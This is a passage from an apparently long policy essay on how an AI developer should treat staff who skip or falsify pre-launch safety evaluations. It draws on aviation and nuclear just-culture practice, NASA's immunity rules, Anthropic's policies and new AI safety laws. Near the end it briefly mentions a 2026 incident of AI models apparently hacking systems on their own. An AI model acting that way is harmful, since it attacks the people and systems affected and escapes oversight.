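After a harmless launch, the engineer and the director may both conclude that the evaluation didn't matter. Hudson and colleagues quote a formula from Rebecca Free's research on railway accidents: "Violation + Error = Death/Disaster". A skipped evaluation does harm only if something else also goes wrong, for example if the developers have misjudged what the model can do and someone uses it to build a weapon. Most violations are therefore harmless. Hudson and colleagues also cite a study of American airline cockpits that classified 54 percent of errors as intentional non-compliance but found that only 2 percent of those violations had consequences for the flight.

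An engineer who skips a safety evaluation may never find out whether it caused trouble, while a pilot who takes a shortcut usually finds out before landing. Someone could misuse the model months later in another country, and investigators might be unable to connect the attack to the missing test. James Reason separates successful actions from correct ones, since people can achieve what they intended and still have acted negligently or recklessly. A launch without complaints is successful in that sense, but the company can learn almost nothing from it about whether releasing the model was correct.

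Colleagues are also less reliable judges of a skipped safety evaluation than of a slip in a hospital laboratory. Peers judging an engineer might own shares in the company, have worked toward the same launch and have skipped the same test. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers have a commercial incentive to deploy and that they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready, not to find as many failures as possible. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people at AI companies who urge caution now have to overcome those who urge speed, much as engineers did at NASA.

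Barkett and colleagues support their argument with three disasters: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how organizations drift toward failure but not how often the drift ends in disaster. Even if AI developers drift less than Barkett and colleagues fear, the shared incentive is a good reason to include outsiders on the jury. Suitable outsiders may be hard to find because, as Barkett and colleagues note, the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. An outsider who understands the work may therefore come from a competitor.

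A restorative process has a different problem because the people most at risk may be strangers who have never heard of the company. There is no patient or bereaved family to describe what happened to them. A biosecurity specialist could speak for the public, and colleagues who relied on a false record could speak for themselves. The public most urgently needs someone to run the missing test, and that is clear enough without a meeting.

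This case is easier than most in one respect, because the company can still evaluate the model after launch, whereas a nurse can't take back an injection. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it for five days while the engineer completes the test. If people have already downloaded copies, the company can't recall them, but it can still warn the authorities about what it finds. Either way, an admission on Friday is far more useful than one six months later, which is a strong reason to treat people leniently when they come forward quickly.

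### Whether catastrophic stakes justify stricter treatment

An airline can learn from a near miss and coach the pilot, but there may be no equivalent chance to learn if an untested model helps someone start an epidemic. Supporters of stricter treatment can also argue that people who run biological-risk evaluations know what the tests are for, so they have less excuse for overlooking the danger. A reprimand may do little to deter people when a successful launch brings large rewards.

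Others have argued for deterrence in aviation and nuclear power. In 1996, mechanics loaded oxygen generators into the hold of a ValuJet airliner without fitting safety caps. The generators caught fire and 110 people died. Dekker quotes the editor of Aviation Week, who supported the prosecutors and thought people needed some fear of being prosecuted for not doing their jobs correctly. The NRC argues more specifically for deterring deliberate falsehoods, because fabricated data could hide a significant defect from the people responsible for finding it.

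The NRC explains that its deliberate misconduct rule applies to individuals as well as companies, and that it covers people whose misconduct would have caused a violation if nobody had detected it. But the person must know that the act or omission would break a rule, so the NRC's rule does not cover a lapse like the forgotten run. The engineer who followed her team's habit would be in more trouble under a rule like this than under Marx's model, because believing the shortcut was safe would not excuse her for knowingly breaking a rule.

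The main argument against harsher punishment is that it may change what people reveal more than what they do. Dekker describes the aftermath of a 1995 turboprop crash near Palmerston North, New Zealand, that killed four people. Prosecutors charged the pilots with manslaughter and won access to the cockpit voice recording. Other pilots soon began disabling the voice recorders on their own flights. If an AI developer announces that it will dismiss anyone who skips an evaluation, staff may run more evaluations, but they may also falsify more records, hiding gaps in testing that are most dangerous when the stakes are highest.

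After two major accidents in the spring of 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City adopted a "Just Culture" policy and used punishment more to create a "culture of discipline", according to a federal investigation quoted by Hudson and colleagues. In March 2005, when the policy was less than a year old, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 workers. Workers told another inquiry that staff had commonly ignored procedures before the disaster. Someone could conclude that BP had punished people too much, or that it had let them break rules for too long beforehand.

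Organizations can also respond to high stakes by tightening their standards and watching the work more closely. Reason describes research on an American aircraft carrier and an air traffic control center, where certain kinds of error, even minor ones, could quickly threaten the whole system. Both organizations discouraged learning by trial and error in those areas and investigated errors immediately. They also encouraged staff to report errors, without becoming more relaxed about the errors themselves. ONR regulates an industry where a serious accident could be catastrophic, yet its guide recommends the same three responses as Marx.

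High stakes should nevertheless affect how a company judges a knowing choice, because recklessness requires a substantial risk, and the size of the possible harm helps determine whether a risk is substantial. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths averages one death per untested launch. An engineer or director who knew those figures could not reasonably dismiss the risk as minor. One who had never thought about them would still be at most negligent, however terrible the result.

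The stakes also justify acting sooner to protect the public. A company can take someone off safety evaluations if one coaching conversation fails to convince them, even if it would allow more chances in a less dangerous job. It doesn't have to call this punishment or claim the person was reckless. The same applies to a director who shows no sign of understanding why the test matters, and moving him may do more good because he sets everyone else's deadlines.

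### Conclusions that hold under every approach

The company should run the missing evaluation immediately, whatever it decides about fault. None of the approaches offers a reason to discipline the engineer who forgot a run or the one who believed the director's false waiver. No approach clears the engineer who recorded the test as done, although her result under Reason's tree is no worse than that of the engineer who followed her team's habit. The company should also investigate the director's choices in all six versions, even where it finds little fault with him.

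The result of the late evaluation should not change how much anyone is at fault. But if it shows that the model is dangerous, the company will owe more to the people it endangered and may have to withdraw the model.

The approaches still disagree about whether the engineer who followed her team's habit should face any discipline, and about how accountable the engineer without computers should be for keeping quiet. The company can settle much of that disagreement in advance by telling staff exactly what to do when they can't complete a test on time.

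## Rules and procedures an AI developer would need

An engineer who can't finish a safety evaluation before a launch needs a better option than skipping it or keeping quiet. The company can give her a form for requesting an exception, on which she states which test is missing, why it is missing, what the team knows without it, and when she could finish it. The form has to be short, because people in a hurry would skip a long one.

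An unanswered request should count as a refusal. The engineer whose director never replied about the computers would then have stopped the launch just by asking. The company could also use the requests to see where its schedules are failing. If a team asks to skip the same five-day test before five launches in a row, somebody should either allow more time for it or explain why the company still requires it.

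### Exceptions and the power to delay a launch

Only one named person, with a named deputy, should be able to grant an exception, and only in writing, so that an engineer who hears that the safety committee has waived a test can check whether it did. The person who grants exceptions shouldn't also be responsible for the launch, because their own deadline could influence the decision. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes a similar separation for larger companies, in which the executive who monitors the most serious risks has no responsibility for research or product development.

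Many more people should be able to delay a launch than to grant an exception, because a mistaken delay lasts a few days, whereas a mistaken exception could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Any member of the evaluation team could therefore be allowed to hold a release until the named person reviews it, with no penalty for an honest objection that turns out to be wrong. The release software could also block any model that has neither a complete set of results nor a signed exception. That would have caught the mistake of the engineer who forgot one of her twenty runs.

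Employees who know that a test is missing need the power to hold a release while they report the problem to executives. Executives can already delay launches. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But executives can act on a missing test only after hearing about it, and the people who know may work several levels below them.

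The people running the test also need the resources to finish it. Under the European Commission code, companies' management bodies oversee whether the people managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Reserving computers for evaluations would have spared the engineer her dilemma.

### Investigators, panels and appeals

The people who investigate an incident should not decide on discipline. Staff will tell an investigator more if their answers can't be used to punish them. The investigators would publish the causes and recommend repairs, while a separate panel would decide on discipline using test logs, messages and its own interviews. This takes more time, and the panel may miss something the investigators heard in confidence, so the company would have to accept that some people will escape a penalty.

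Investigators who understand the work but have no stake in it are hard to find. NASA staffs its aviation reporting system with retired controllers and mechanics, and with active and retired pilots. An AI developer could similarly hire people who used to run evaluations and no longer own shares in the company.

The panel needs peers, who know how the work is done, and at least one outsider, because the peers may have skipped the same test themselves. It should publish anonymous summaries of its decisions so that staff can see which conduct counts as culpable and later panels can treat similar cases alike.

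Most of these verdicts depend on what the employee knew, and an appeal gives her a chance to correct mistakes about that. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal.

Executives should go through the same process as everyone else. If the policy exempts the people who set launch dates, staff will conclude that it exists to find someone junior to blame. Only the panel should differ. For a director or chief executive, it should consist of independent board members and outsiders, because nobody who reports to an executive can judge them safely.

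### NASA's immunity rule as a model

The aviation reporting system also protects people who report, under written terms that NASA bases on the current FAA circular, 00-46F, and regulation 91.25. The conditions for waiving a penalty are still essentially the ones Reason quoted: the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the person has had a clean record for five years, and they reported it within ten days.

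The waiver matters when the FAA hears of a violation from someone else. The regulation separately bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in any disciplinary action. Crimes and accidents are the exceptions, according to the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, the version before the current one. It also records that NASA had kept reporters' identities confidential for more than 34 years without a breach. However, if someone uses the system to report a crime or accident, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

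An AI developer could adopt this structure, but some of its terms would work badly. "Inadvertent," for example, is narrower than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. The engineer who tested last week's version of a model could be denied a waiver for the same reason, because she chose which version to test even if she didn't mean to break a rule. A clearer rule would protect anyone who did not realize they were skipping a required test.

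The exclusion for accidents would also make protection depend on luck, because an engineer would lose her immunity if the model later hurt someone. A company can drop this exclusion from its own rules, although it can't stop prosecutors from acting.

Ten days is too long when the model is already in use, because an engineer's report lets the company run the missing test now, while a pilot's report mostly helps to prevent the next incident. A limit of one working day from when she notices the gap would be more suitable. The company could still accept some late reports. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* describes a separate program for airlines, in which a review committee decides whether to accept a late report according to what is best for safety.

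The five-year condition is useful, but it counts only violations that the FAA has found. Under the same rule at an AI developer, an engineer who had skipped five evaluations without being caught would still have a clean record. A company that adopts the condition has to record each confirmed violation, even when it imposes no penalty, or it can't tell whether someone who reports a violation has committed one before.

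### Whether to protect a deliberate skip

NASA's terms give no immunity to an engineer who knowingly skips an evaluation and admits it the next day. The best reason to protect her is that the company may have no other way of finding out. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone will discover the skip, and that she would then lose her job, which she values at a year's pay. Her expected loss from staying silent is 1.2 months' pay (0.1 × 12). If the penalty for confessing is larger than that, she has an incentive to stay silent and leave the model untested, though her conscience may still lead her to confess.

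The best reason not to protect an employee who skips a required test and then confesses is that she could plan to do both. She could skip the test, collect her bonus for an on-time launch and confess the next morning. Colleagues who delayed their own launches to finish testing would see that following the rule had cost them money. Her confession also couldn't undo whatever users did with the model overnight.

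Nobody has measured whether immunity leads people to report deliberate omissions, so a company has to choose a policy without good evidence. Full immunity seems too generous and ordinary discipline too harsh, and the FAA's enforcement policy suggests something in between. *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older FAA circular, lists whether the violation was deliberate and the violator's attitude, experience and responsibility among the factors that determine a penalty. A company could promise that anyone who confesses within a day, before an investigation starts, will keep their job and face a small, published penalty. They would also give up any bonus tied to the launch, which removes most of the gain from planning the omission and confession in advance. Each person could use the promise only once in five years.

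More frequent audits would allow a larger penalty for engineers who confess. If the chance of discovery rose from 10 to 50 percent, silence would cost the engineer six months' pay on average, so confessing would be attractive even with a substantial penalty.

A promise of leniency for people who confess should have stricter terms for false records, because others act on them. An engineer who corrects the record before launch deserves most of the credit for preventing the harm. One who waits until after the launch should not be guaranteed her job. The promise should offer senior staff less than junior staff, since a director who confesses after a profitable launch may already have gained what he wanted from the false record.

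If a whole team habitually skips a required step, judging each confession separately would take months and encourage people to wait for someone else to go first. A single amnesty of, say, two weeks would work better. Anyone could report past skips without penalty during that time, and the company would enforce the rule afterward.

### Anthropic's policies on noncompliance

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, which took effect on July 8, 2026, allows staff to submit "anonymous or identified reports regarding potential noncompliance". They can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate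 promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms the report, and to protect the person who made it from retaliation. Anthropic updates the board quarterly and promptly tells it about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk, which the company may also disclose to the public.

The same officer approves deployment decisions, oversees whether the policy has enough resources, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. An employee who reports that a model went out without a required test may therefore be criticizing a launch that the officer approved. The alternative recipients for reports reduce this problem, and would reduce it more if the policy required investigators to be independent of the officer too.

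The governance section contains no procedure for requesting an exception, no range of penalties and no appeal. Anthropic does commit to describing noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards in public risk reports, which it issues every three to six months. It will also hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments. Both would reveal a missed step, but probably well after the launch.

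A small episode from 2024 shows why a developer needs a procedure for approving exceptions. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In a review still posted on its website, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra time produced better evaluations and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay may well have been sensible, but the review does not mention anyone approving it in advance. When a company relaxes a deadline after missing it, it is hard to tell whether its reasons were good, and a dated, signed exception would have shown whether they were.

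Anthropic has a separate staff policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation. It released an updated version internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24. According to Anthropic, the update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. Asking informally could help an employee who is unsure whether last week's version of a model is close enough to the current one to test instead.

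AIWI, a group that supports AI industry whistleblowers, examined the first published version and pointed out that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covered breaches of the safety framework but left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. It seemed to be open to outside research partners and testing organizations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic between its summer and late-2025 reviews of the industry. This is mildly reassuring, though people who fear retaliation are unlikely to make their cases public.

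### Legal duties in late 2026

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version signed March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

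The EU code's safety chapter is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led its drafting. Companies that sign it commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission text lists example indicators of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks from its models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The wording covers anyone who learned the information while working for the company, which would seem to include contractors. Because these are only examples, a company could miss one and still argue that its culture is healthy.

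California law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with its own published safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty for one violation is now less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

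Under these provisions, an engineer's false record becomes a legal problem for her employer. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. If the summary includes a test that she only pretended to run, the company may have an excuse because it believed her. Once she confesses, the company can hardly keep claiming in good faith that the test was run.

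The law also affects where a company should put its exception procedure. A properly granted exception complies with the published framework if the procedure is part of it, but if the procedure appears only in a staff handbook, the company may be breaking the law even when the right person approved the exception. Some companies might respond by writing frameworks so loose that nothing could violate them, which would also leave staff unsure what they have to do. Publishing the number of exceptions each year would make a loose framework harder to hide.

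SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs biological-risk evaluations would almost certainly qualify. She may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or her own managers if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Senior officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except any that accuse them.

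Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who is eligible for protection. Contractors lost their protection under the new provisions, which matters because developers often use outside companies to build or run evaluations. Employees outside the covered group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute.

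The protections may complicate discipline for someone who confesses. By telling her manager that she skipped a required evaluation, the engineer may also be disclosing that the company violated SB 53. If she shows that this disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. That would be difficult if the company learned of the skip only from her. A court might, however, decide that the law protects her disclosure but not the conduct she disclosed. A small penalty, announced in advance and applied to everyone, would be easier to defend than a dismissal.

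New York and Illinois will soon add their own requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendment, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state's whistleblower rules will take effect a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits could make it harder to hide a skipped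 evaluation if the auditors check test logs as well as written policies.

California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations, not yet law, for baseline safety standards set by the government, independent testing throughout development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement, also mentions two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

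### Confidential reports and duties to disclose

A company that promises staff complete confidentiality may have to break that promise, because it must report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the EU code, it must send regulators an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. The report must describe the chain of events, and the company later adds an analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

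A skipped evaluation that has harmed nobody would not usually count as an incident under either set of rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's definition is too narrow to cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident. The EU code may still require disclosure, because companies that sign it give regulators a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Learning that nobody ran the biological-risk test would often be such a reason.

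The conflict between protecting employees' identities and reporting to regulators is limited, because regulators mostly need to know what happened, not who did it. The EU code's list of required information does not include employees' names. A company can therefore promise to keep names out of its reports wherever the law allows, while warning staff that it may have to disclose the events. This protects people only partly in a small team, because anyone who knows who ran the biological tests will know who missed one.

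California exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 officials will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries. Denmark's experience supports the exemption, because reports to its aviation regulator fell by half after the regulator had to disclose their contents. But the exemption means outsiders have to trust the state to act on the reports, and the people a model endangers may never hear about a missing test unless the company tells them, which it can do without naming anyone.

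A court may order a company to hand over interview notes even if the company promised to keep them confidential. Having lawyers conduct the interviews may keep some notes out of court, but it also makes it harder to share the lessons with other engineers. Investigators can record fewer names and let an outside body hold the identities of people who report, as NASA does for pilots. They should also tell each person, before the first question, who might read the answers.

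A company that has to explain an incident within days may blame someone before it understands the causes. The EU code lets companies record that they don't yet have some of the information, and SB 53 lets them amend a report later. So the first report can describe the missing test and what the company is doing about it, and leave any judgment about the engineer to the panel.
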